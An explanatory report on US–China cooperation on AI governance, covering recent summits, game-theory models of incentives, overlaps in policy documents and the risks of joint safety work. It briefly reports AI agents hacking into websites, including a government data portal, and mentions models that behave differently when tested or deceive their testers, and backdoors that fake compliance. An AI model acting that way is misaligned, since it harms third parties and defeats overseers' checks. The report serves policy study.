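# Which areas of AI governance rival states can cooperate on

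## What international cooperation on AI means and who the rivals are

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) covers the ways governments try to manage the technology together, such as joint declarations, shared tests and emergency phone lines. Much of it takes place among allies, and it is harder between rivals. Rivals here are states that compete with each other for security and technological advantage. The main rivals in AI are the United States and China, its two leading powers.

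The US and Chinese governments compete and cooperate at the same time. On Monday 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Three days later, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and discussed keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, defended both the restrictions and the talks on television the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

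The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also leads for Washington in the AI talks with Beijing. A split between hawks in one department and diplomats in another therefore doesn't explain why Washington pursued both. Bessent says the understanding on human control has "nothing to do with competition". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump believes the United States is ahead, and that this confidence gives him room to approve the talks. If Chan is right, a smaller lead could make Washington less willing to talk.

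### Cooperation, coordination and collaboration

Scholars often use "coordination" and "cooperation" interchangeably. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them. In coordination, several parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, then pursue those goals separately. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards beneficial uses but set up no joint effort to act on it.

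Collaboration means carrying out an activity together. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies set up to study and test advanced models, collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise. Cooperation is the general word for both.

The distinction between coordination and collaboration matters little to allies but a good deal to rivals, because coordination lets each side work separately and keep its secrets, while collaboration exposes its people and methods to the other side. Rivals have collaborated before. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear arms agreements.

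### Feasible, useful, and merely said

An arrangement is feasible if both rivals could accept it and would have reason to keep to it. It can be feasible but do too little good to be worth having, or be worth having but not feasible.

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to the White House, though the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit still refers to a "China-US AI Dialogue". Such an agreement requires little of either country and reduces no obvious risk. At the other extreme, a treaty that limited AI the way arms control treaties limit missiles might do a great deal of good, but Chan calls one "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

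There is a reasonable case for starting with modest but feasible cooperation. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Michelle Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says the two sides may want to begin with something easy because early results build trust. His example is farm trade, which he considers much simpler than AI or chips. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University is more pessimistic about the same meetings. He says Beijing wanted to buy time and keep the talks going, and succeeded. His comment appears in *Dincolo de strălucirea summitului*, a Reuters analysis that Digi24 republished in Romanian. The two men disagree about what comes next, and three summits in one year have not produced the harder agreement that would support Chen's view.

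States can also agree in words without changing what they do. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Zongyuan Zoe Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' official summaries of the May 2026 summit and finds that both claim "stability" but mean different things by it. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is weaker still. Neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also said after Shenzhen that both leaders want regulations, yet he has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

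A workable way to judge an agreement is to ask what an official, a company or an army now does differently because of it. If nobody can name a change, such as a test that someone now runs or a call that someone now has to make, the agreement is still only words. It can be a first step, but it is weak evidence that more will follow.

### Four areas where rivals might cooperate

The first candidate is preventing extreme risks, meaning risks of mass casualties or lasting loss of human control over AI systems. The simplest agreement is that humans, and never an AI system, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents agreed to that in November 2024. A more demanding agreement would have each government make its companies check, before releasing a model, whether it helps people build biological weapons.

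Technical standards are agreed documents that set terms, methods or requirements. They are usually voluntary until a law or contract adopts them. A simple standard for testing whether a model can be made to give dangerous instructions would specify how many attempts testers make, what kinds of request they use, and what counts as a failure. American and Chinese failure rates would then be comparable, without either country having to hand over a model.

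Scientific cooperation could be as modest as two laboratories, one in each country, publishing a joint paper on an open problem, such as how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Researchers can do this without waiting for diplomats. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017. However, most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author, so the base for cooperation is small.

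Reporting AI incidents is the last of the four. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, under stricter definitions, serious harm. Definitions vary by jurisdiction. A minimal agreement would give each side a phone number to call and list the events it must report to the other. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up such a channel but did not publish a list of events.

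These areas overlap. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the planned dialogue as covering both testing methods and an alert channel. An exchange about testing might help prevent an extreme risk and might lead to a standard, and it needs scientists from the start. The areas differ mostly in how much each side has to promise and disclose.

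### Frontier models and the companies that build them

Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out tasks on the internet. Models that count as frontier today will soon be ordinary.

In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build these models. Their best-known Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. In *المعركة التالية هي حرب الرقائق* ("The next battle is the chip war"), the economic historian Chris Miller (2026) gives figures that suggest how uneven the contest is financially. Investors valued Anthropic at 1.5 trillion dollars after its stock market listing and Z.ai at 22 billion. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue reached one billion dollars in August 2026, when Anthropic's was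 65 times as high. Revenue is a fair guide to how much computing power a company can afford, though a poor measure of what its models can do.

The companies also hold most of the information. They train the models, run them on machines they own or rent, and keep the test results and activity logs. A government that wants to know what a model can do, or what it has done, has to ask the company, pass a law that makes the company answer, or build its own testing body and negotiate access. The problem of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks online by themselves) getting out of control became prominent in 2026, after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

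This complicates diplomacy because Washington can warn Beijing only about events it knows of, and it may know only what an American company has chosen or been required to disclose. When a government makes a promise about frontier models, it is largely promising how its companies will behave.

### Why the risks cross borders, and what states signed at Bletchley

The Australian portal case is also an example of a risk that crosses borders, because an American company's system broke into a third country's server. Agents work over the internet, so the distance between developer and victim hardly matters. Models can cross borders too. Miller notes that Xi has publicly embraced open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once those files are released, no government can recall them.

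Both states also face deliberate misuse of AI by people who answer to neither. Both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs obtaining powerful AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). A disease engineered with a model's help would spread regardless of where the model came from, so each country is at risk from the other's weakest safeguards.

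The rivalry itself creates a further danger, because an accident that two friendly governments would probably sort out over the phone could be mistaken for an attack. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He argues that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

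Many AI risks are not shared between rivals. A biased hiring tool or a faulty benefits algorithm mostly harms people in the country that uses it, so a rival has little reason to care. The argument from shared danger therefore supports cooperation on only a fairly narrow part of AI governance.

Governments endorsed that argument in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberately or by accident. They agreed to identify the risks they share and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each country would develop its own policies according to risk, working with others where appropriate,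 and the signatories accepted that national approaches might differ. They also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety.

By the definitions above, the Bletchley Declaration is coordination, with a promise of some collaboration in research. Its signatories accepted no inspections, reporting duties or limits on development. It does show that the United States and China could sign the same description of the danger, which is a useful starting point for a common policy.

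### Official US–China contacts on AI

AI was first on the agenda of a US–China summit in 2023, under President Biden. Officials from the two countries then held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Under Trump, the contacts have taken place largely through the economic relationship. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (David Lawder, 2026) reports that the delegations at the May 2026 Beijing summit discussed ways to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. China then confirmed that a formal dialogue would follow.

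The first session took place in September. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI at the Geneva meeting two years earlier. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, chaired the September session, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Discussing AI alongside tariffs and soybeans gives it regular attention from senior officials, but also means that a trade dispute could interrupt the AI dialogue.

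The Washington summit took place days later. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written on 25 September, said the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry gave a similar account.

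UDN reported that the next round would be on 27 November, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. Trump has since told Fox News that Xi will attend the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami in mid-December, according to the Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026).

| Date | Contact | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Both governments join the Bletchley Declaration | The Declaration |
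| 2023 | Biden and Xi discuss AI, its first appearance as a summit topic | Bucknall and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Officials hold a dedicated AI dialogue in Geneva | Bucknall and colleagues |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree on human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Bucknall and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi reach a trade truce in Busan that covers chipmaking tools | Miller |
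| May 2026 | Delegations discuss AI safeguards at the Beijing summit | Lawder |
| September 2026 | Bessent and He chair the first AI dialogue within the trade consultations | UDN |
| September 2026 | Washington summit: the two sides announce a continuing dialogue and an incident channel | Berkowitz |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss human control of AI in Shenzhen | The Straits Times |
| 27 November 2026 | Date set for the next dialogue round; meeting unconfirmed | UDN |
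| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami, where Trump expects to meet Xi | AiF |

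## How incentives to cooperate differ between areas

Some agreements are easier to keep than others, largely because states gain less by breaking them. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, uses payoff tables to compare such situations. In each of the four tables that follow, the United States chooses a row and China chooses a column. Each cell lists the outcome's value to the United States, then its value to China. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

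An outcome is an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. This makes equilibria stable, as W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains, but they can still be bad for both sides.

### Choosing a common standard

Two rival states may both want to test AI models the same way so that they can compare results, but each may prefer the method its own companies already use.

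| | China uses the American method | China uses the Chinese method |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses the American method** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **US uses the Chinese method** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. If the two countries settle on the American method, China gets 3 and would get only 1 if it switched alone. China would prefer its own method but has no reason to cheat, so the agreement is self-enforcing, and the hard part is deciding whose method to use.

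Game theorists call this a coordination game, using "coordination" in a different sense from pursuing shared goals separately. In 1982, the political scientist Arthur Stein put product standards and the conventions for radio and air traffic in this class. He put the US–Soviet arms talks in another class, where each side is tempted to cheat. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) describes the distinction and then criticises it.

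Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* exam’s broadcasting, radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing. It finds that states mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which neither side can do better unless the other does worse. The states' interests and relative power explained the outcomes. Power matters partly because, as Fearon argues, the state that loses less without an agreement can hold out longer, so it tends to get its preferred terms.

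Technical standards for AI fit this table fairly well, with two exceptions. First, outsiders can't easily see whether a company ran a safety test as the standard requires, whereas anyone can see when a plug doesn't fit a socket. A company that claims to follow a costly standard but quietly does less may benefit, in which case the agreement no longer enforces itself. Second, a government may want incompatible standards to keep a rival's products out of its market, and then the two sides no longer share an interest in matching.

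### Restraint when each side gains by cheating

If two rival governments promise to hold back powerful models until they pass demanding safety tests, each would most like the other to wait while its own companies release theirs.

| | China restrains | China does not restrain |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US does not restrain** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China keeps its promise of restraint, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by cheating and 3 by keeping its own promise. If China cheats, the United States gets 1 by cheating too and 0 by keeping its promise. The United States does better by cheating in both cases, and the same is true for China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries end up with 1, though each would have got 3 if both had kept their promises.

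Governments deal with each other repeatedly, however, so each can make its future restraint conditional on the other's. Whether that is enough depends on five quantities:

- T is what a government gets in each period when it cheats and the other side restrains (here 5).
- R is what it gets when both restrain (3).
- P is what it gets when neither does (1).
- δ, the Greek letter delta, is the weight it gives to a payoff one period later compared with the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period counts as 9 today. Impatience lowers δ, and so does doubt that the relationship will last.
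- k is the number of periods for which a cheat collects T before the other side finds out and responds.

Assume that once either side discovers cheating, both give up restraint for good. A government that keeps its promise receives R in every period, and that stream is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A government that cheats receives T for k periods and P in every period afterwards, which is worth [T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

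R ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ,

and rearranging gives

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other side discovers cheating after one period, δ must be at least 0.5. If discovery takes four periods, δ⁴ must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.84. The last column below gives the thresholds for a government that minds open competition less, with P at 2 instead of 1.

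| Periods before cheating is discovered (k) | Lowest δ that sustains restraint, P = 1 | Lowest δ that sustains restraint, P = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Slow detection therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, just as impatience does. Two governments with δ at 0.8 and P at 1 can sustain restraint if they detect cheating within three periods, but not if detection takes four. Faster monitoring could save their agreement even if neither government became more patient or honest. The last column also matters, because a government that expects to do well in an open race is harder to hold to any promise.

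Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time, and adds that two equally powerful states can more easily enforce an even deal than a lopsided one. With the payoffs above, if an agreement gives one side 4 and the other 2, the side with 2 needs a δ of 0.75 when detection takes one period and 0.93 when it takes four.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is his example of quick detection. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on how many on-site inspections the Soviets would allow or how inspectors would conduct them. The narrower treaty avoided this dispute because each country could easily tell if the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere, and could then resume its own tests. Training an AI model inside a data centre is much less conspicuous than testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere.

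Limits on AI development match this table most closely, but the comparison fails if a few periods of undetected cheating give the cheating state a lasting lead. The calculation assumes that retaliation still hurts when it comes. Fearon points out that if cheating shifts the later balance of power, even answering each breach in kind may fail, because the victim may no longer be able to do much about it. Some people expect advanced AI to bring such a lead. If they are right, the δ values above are too optimistic.

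### Restraint that depends on confidence

A government may not want to let an AI system make decisions about nuclear weapons, but still hesitate to rule it out if it suspects that its rival will use one and react faster in a crisis. This is an assurance problem, meaning that the government will hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too.

| | China restrains | China does not restrain |
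|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US does not restrain** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In such areas, a government does best to restrain itself if and only if it expects its rival to do the same, so mutual restraint and mutual refusal are both equilibria.

Suppose the United States thinks China will show restraint with probability p. Restraint then gives the United States an expected payoff of 4p, while refusing gives it a certain payoff of 3, so restraint is the better choice only if p is above 75%. If each government is only 70% sure that the other will show restraint, both will refuse, even though both would prefer joint restraint and neither wants to cheat.

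Better information can raise p, a state's confidence that its rival will also show restraint. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft with agreed sensors over one another's territory. The observed country may inspect the aircraft first. The other way to make restraint more attractive is to reduce the danger of being the only one to show it. If lone restraint were worth 2 instead of 0, the necessary confidence would fall from 75% to 50%. Lone restraint is presumably less dangerous for a country whose nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack, because its leaders don't have to rush their decisions.

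The November 2024 agreement on human control over nuclear use fits this pattern better than the prisoner's dilemma if neither military wants to automate the decision, which outsiders cannot tell from a joint statement. If officials came to believe that being the only side with a faster, automated system was worth 5 instead of 3, the payoffs would become those of a prisoner's dilemma, and confidence in the other side's restraint would no longer help.

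### Safety that depends on the least careful party

Two countries can also fail to protect themselves because one is careless. A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone, whoever pays for it, and some global public goods depend on the states that contribute least. Scott Barrett's *Why cooperate?* calls this the problem of weakest links. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI.

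Suppose adopting strict safeguards against misuse lowers a country's payoff by 1. The protection adds 4 to each country's payoff, but only if both countries adopt the safeguards, because criminals can otherwise use models from the lax country.

| | China adopts strict safeguards | China stays lax |
|---|---|---|
| **US adopts strict safeguards** | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| **US stays lax** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

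The logic is the same as for assurance, though here a country needs only 25% confidence in the other for strict safeguards to be worthwhile. The remedy can differ, however. If strict safeguards cost one country 5, perhaps because it has few engineers who can build them, it will stay lax whatever its rival does, and reassurance will not help. But if the other, more careful country paid 2 of the 5, both would be better off by 1 than with no safeguards at all.

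Smallpox eradication is the classic case. When the campaign began, the disease was killing over a million people a year, according to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, and success required every country's active cooperation. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Barrett argues in The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* that the incentives get worse near the end of such a campaign. The last country with the disease can free the whole world of it, but that country counts only its own benefit. Its neighbours' success has also lowered its risk of infection, which gives it even less reason to eliminate the disease.

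Misuse of AI resembles this situation, especially where a model could help someone engineer a disease. One difference is that good hospitals and secure computer networks can limit the harm from another country's carelessness. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) would call this a weaker-link case, in which the smallest contribution counts most but the others also count. It argues that weaker-link goods need different institutions from better-shot goods, where the largest contribution counts most. Another difference is that a company in a third country could release a dangerous model even if the United States and China were both careful.

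Safety research is often closer to the better-shot case. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to stop models deceiving their testers and publishes it, everyone can use it. Bucknall and colleagues cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. It did so because an accidental Soviet detonation would have endangered Americans too, and because it could explain the early devices without revealing sensitive weapons information. The sharing did not depend on a treaty. The main obstacle to this kind of sharing is that a rival may learn more than the safety technique.

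Scientific cooperation needs firmer promises when a project costs more than one country wants to pay. Bucknall and colleagues give the International Space Station and ITER, a fusion project that includes rival powers, as examples. Research on AI safety usually costs far less than a fusion reactor, so sharing costs is a weaker reason for rivals to work on it together.

### Why a long future helps and hurts

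Incident reporting combines different kinds of incentives. When two governments agree on the form of a warning, they are choosing a common standard. But each would also like to hear about the other's accidents while keeping quiet about its own, which is closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

Fearon thinks this sort of mixture is normal. In almost every area, he argues, states first have to bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, and then have to enforce it. He criticizes scholars for arguing over which payoff table fits a case, which requires them to know the governments' preferences, and then treating the chosen table as the whole problem. The tables help show what could go wrong once an agreement exists, but they are much less informative about whether the two sides will reach one.

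His own model combines the two stages. Two states must agree on one of two deals, and each prefers a different one. Both lose something until they agree. Each can hold out in the hope that the other will give in first, and when one does, they begin the repeated prisoner's dilemma under the agreed terms.

When states expect an agreement to last for decades, it is easier to enforce, because a state that cheats risks losing more future benefits. But the terms are harder to settle, because each state gains more from better terms and loses relatively little by waiting another year for them.

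In Fearon's numerical example, winning the argument over terms is worth 20% more than losing it, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the least efficient equilibrium of his model, the two states take a year on average to reach agreement, and they agree within the first year about 63% of the time. If leaders discount the future by only 5% a year, the same formula gives an average wait of two years and about a 39% chance of agreement within the first year. More patient governments would therefore take longer to reach an agreement, though they would keep it more reliably.

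The result depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are on offer. If the states can propose any compromise and know each other's true position, they agree immediately in standard bargaining models. If they don't know each other's position, long delays can return, because a state can hold out to show that it is able to wait. Fearon concedes that the general case has no clear theoretical answer, and he doesn't predict a long stalemate every time.

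His historical evidence is suggestive. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, governments made the decisive concessions in 1967 only as the American negotiators' legal authority was about to expire. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He wanted to keep that advantage for later bargaining, although he and President Eisenhower considered the arms race costly.

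Both sides can make a similar calculation about AI. Washington can wait if it expects export controls to widen its lead, and Beijing can wait if it expects to catch up. If both expect to gain by waiting, neither will offer much, even though at least one must be wrong. Fearon's argument also suggests that a one-year trial of an incident channel should be easier to negotiate than permanent rules on AI development, because less depends on the exact terms. But each side would also have less to lose by breaking a short trial agreement.

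Fearon also predicts that when nobody expects to enforce an agreement, governments may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. The unwritten understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026, two years after the Biden–Xi agreement on nuclear weapons, looks like the vague kind, though a vague statement can also be an early stage of a serious negotiation. Fearon also warns that when governments argue only about terms, observers may conclude that cheating is not much of a concern. This can be a mistake, because governments often never open talks in the areas where cheating is a concern.

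### Relative gains

So far we have assumed that each government cares only about its own payoff. Rivals may also care about who gains more, because the side that ends up richer or better armed could later use that advantage against the other. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains, and in the late 1980s and 1990s they debated how much it matters.

Joseph Grieco was the best-known advocate of the view that relative gains matter a great deal. His evidence included negotiations between the United States and the European Community over non-tariff trade barriers, in which both sides bargained hard for the larger share. Fearon replies that hard bargaining is weak evidence of a relative-gains problem. Showing such a problem would require evidence that leaders feared the other side would use its gains for military threats or economic extortion, and he finds little sign of that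 in Grieco's case.

Fearon sees the real difficulty as commitment, a kind of problem that Robert Powell had also analysed formally. Relative gains block a deal that would benefit both sides only if the states can't credibly promise not to exploit a future advantage and can't divide the benefits without changing the balance of power.

Duncan Snidal (1991) concludes in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that when only two states are involved, each state's worry that the other will gain more impedes cooperation. He finds that this worry matters much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still when there are more than two competitors.

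The four tables can illustrate his argument if each government subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. China would still accept the American testing method, which would now be worth 1 to it, compared with 0.5 if the two sides use different methods. Strict safeguards against misuse would also remain in place. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the δ needed to sustain restraint rises from 0.50 to 0.78 when detection takes one period, and from 0.84 to 0.94 when it takes four.

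Cooperation suffers most in the assurance game. Joint restraint is worth only 2 to each side, while refusing to restrain when the other side does is still worth 3, so each now has a reason to cheat. With these payoffs, that reason appears once a government subtracts more than a quarter of its rival's payoff from its own. Restraint that depends on confidence in the other side is therefore more fragile between rivals than in the original table.

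Concern about relative gains is probably a bigger obstacle to cooperation between the United States and China than it was in the transatlantic trade talks Grieco studied. The two countries are the clear leaders in AI, and both governments see the technology as a source of military power. The obstacle should be largest for limits on development, where a small difference in compliance could change who is ahead. It should be smallest for goals such as preventing terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon, because success gives neither country much of an edge over the other.

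### What American and Chinese documents have in common

The reliability of a payoff table depends on its assumptions about what governments want. One way to check those assumptions is to read what governments write for their own citizens and companies. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024.

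The collection included national laws, policies and standards, two Chinese proposals for an AI law, and 16 company documents. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted positions addressed to domestic audiences. They read each document in its original language and labelled passages by the risk or type of governance discussed, which gave them 241 Chinese passages and 189 American ones. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and settled differences between their judgements by discussion.

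They called an overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
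| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; models that people cannot interpret or explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

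Most of the strong overlaps involve measures that require little sacrifice from a government and give its rival no advantage. Both countries want reliable products, and neither has to trust the other to get them. Disclosure and controls on computing power, which would probably be needed to police any serious limit on development, are in the bottom row. This pattern fits the payoff tables, though a domestic policy document is indirect evidence of what a government would accept from a rival.

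Some of the moderate overlaps are smaller than they appear. On dangerous capabilities, the question in American documents was whether a model makes a chemical or biological weapon easier to build than the internet alone does. A benchmark from a Chinese state-linked think tank listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee did mention chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, but removed the reference in a later draft.

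The United States and China have also both introduced forms of registration, but the US government was looking for powerful models and the Chinese government for politically influential ones. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences. China required providers to file algorithms that could mobilise public opinion.

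Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge most of their study's weaknesses. They did not formally measure inter-coder reliability, which is how often people labelling the same passages independently agree, so another team might draw the line between moderate and weak elsewhere. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the most important of these documents was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the US government has since rescinded. Stated support also may not lead to action, since a ministry can endorse transparency without disclosing anything. Siddiqui and colleagues add that common ground doesn't show where talks would be most valuable.

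Their first recommendation was that the two governments discuss how to test models for capabilities that matter to national security and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors. American and Chinese officials took up the second topic at the Beijing summit in May 2026, and Bessent has since said he expects an exchange on testing. The two governments have remained interested in both topics despite a change of president and the end of the order on which much of the American evidence rested.

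## What cooperation reveals to a rival

Bessent expects an exchange on testing. If it covers tests of whether AI models can help someone make biological weapons, both countries gain some protection from terrorists. But a good test contains questions that separate answers useful to a weapon maker from harmless ones. A specialist who explains why a question matters also reveals which step in making the weapon is difficult, and a rival's military could use that information.

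A shared interest is not always enough reason to cooperate. Governments also have to consider what each side learns or gains access to by cooperating, which depends heavily on the kind of work they do together.

### Four risks of working together

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of joint technical work on AI safety. One is that the work makes AI more capable everywhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, which tends to make it both safer and more useful. A government that wanted to keep such gains to itself would regret sharing the research, and one that feared the new capability might prefer that nobody did the research. Results can spread widely. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced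 deep learning worldwide.

Cooperation can also help the rival in particular. This worries the leading country most, because a technique that both countries receive at the same time still narrows the gap if the leader already had most of it. American companies that set up joint ventures in China gained customers and staff, but they also significantly boosted China's technology industry.

Some joint work exposes secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure and its weak points, which few governments would share with a rival.

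Finally, a partner may do deliberate harm. It could hide a backdoor (a secret way around a system's controls) in software that both countries then rely on, or use shared computers for a purpose the other side never agreed to.

Governments and universities already screen cooperation on sensitive technology. Universities check foreign collaborators against sanctions lists and look for military links, and a US government committee reviews foreign investments that might affect national security. Bucknall and colleagues find that few of these checks consider what a rival could do with a specific technique.

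### Which technical work carries the least risk

They then apply the four risks to four kinds of work:

- Verification methods check a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing power a training run used.
- Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including developers' safety frameworks and common definitions of an AI incident.
- Infrastructure means the shared computers and software that safety researchers use.
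- Evaluations test what a model can do or how safely it behaves, and two countries may run them jointly.

| | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Minimal: they confirm claims about a system without improving it | Minimal: the parties can agree to check only properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: designing checks for hardware may require details of that hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor that fakes compliance, though open code and rewards for finding flaws reduce the risk |
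| **Protocols** | Minimal: drafters write down what experts already know | Minimal: the parties can keep to knowledge they share | Minimal: drafters can leave out topics that touch national security | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states have used standards to serve their own interests |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate: general tools are useful for other AI work, though not critical to it | Minimal to moderate: the rival could use the tools for its own models, but its partners might notice | Moderate: building on a country's existing systems may mean describing them | Moderate: a partner could divert computing power or tamper with shared software |
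| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate: testers use techniques that bring out a model's full ability, but dedicated capability research matters far more | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn those techniques | Moderate: tests for cyber, chemical or biological dangers draw on specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: sharing test questions does little harm, but access to the other side's model could do more |

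Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they don't advise against the other two. Evaluations are harder partly because a testing technique can also improve a product. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Testers use this instruction to find out how capable a model is, and developers have built it into some reasoning models.

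The ratings are the reasoned judgements of 22 researchers rather than measurements of risk. The researchers don't claim to have covered every risk or every kind of work, and they left the benefits of each area for later research. Leaving out the benefits limits how a government can use the table, because a joint evaluation might be worth a moderate risk and a harmless protocol might achieve nothing.

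Several of the low ratings also assume that the partners leave out the dangerous parts. For example, protocols expose few secrets if drafters avoid national security. The same approach would make evaluations safer too. Bucknall and colleagues say two countries could test models for false or biased answers without revealing sensitive knowledge, so a narrow evaluation may well be safer than an ambitious protocol on a military subject. The topic chosen within an area could matter as much as the area itself.

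The verification ratings cover research on methods. Using those methods inside a rival's data centre is riskier, because the inspectors may see what hardware and security systems the owner has installed.

### How much inspection a rival can accept

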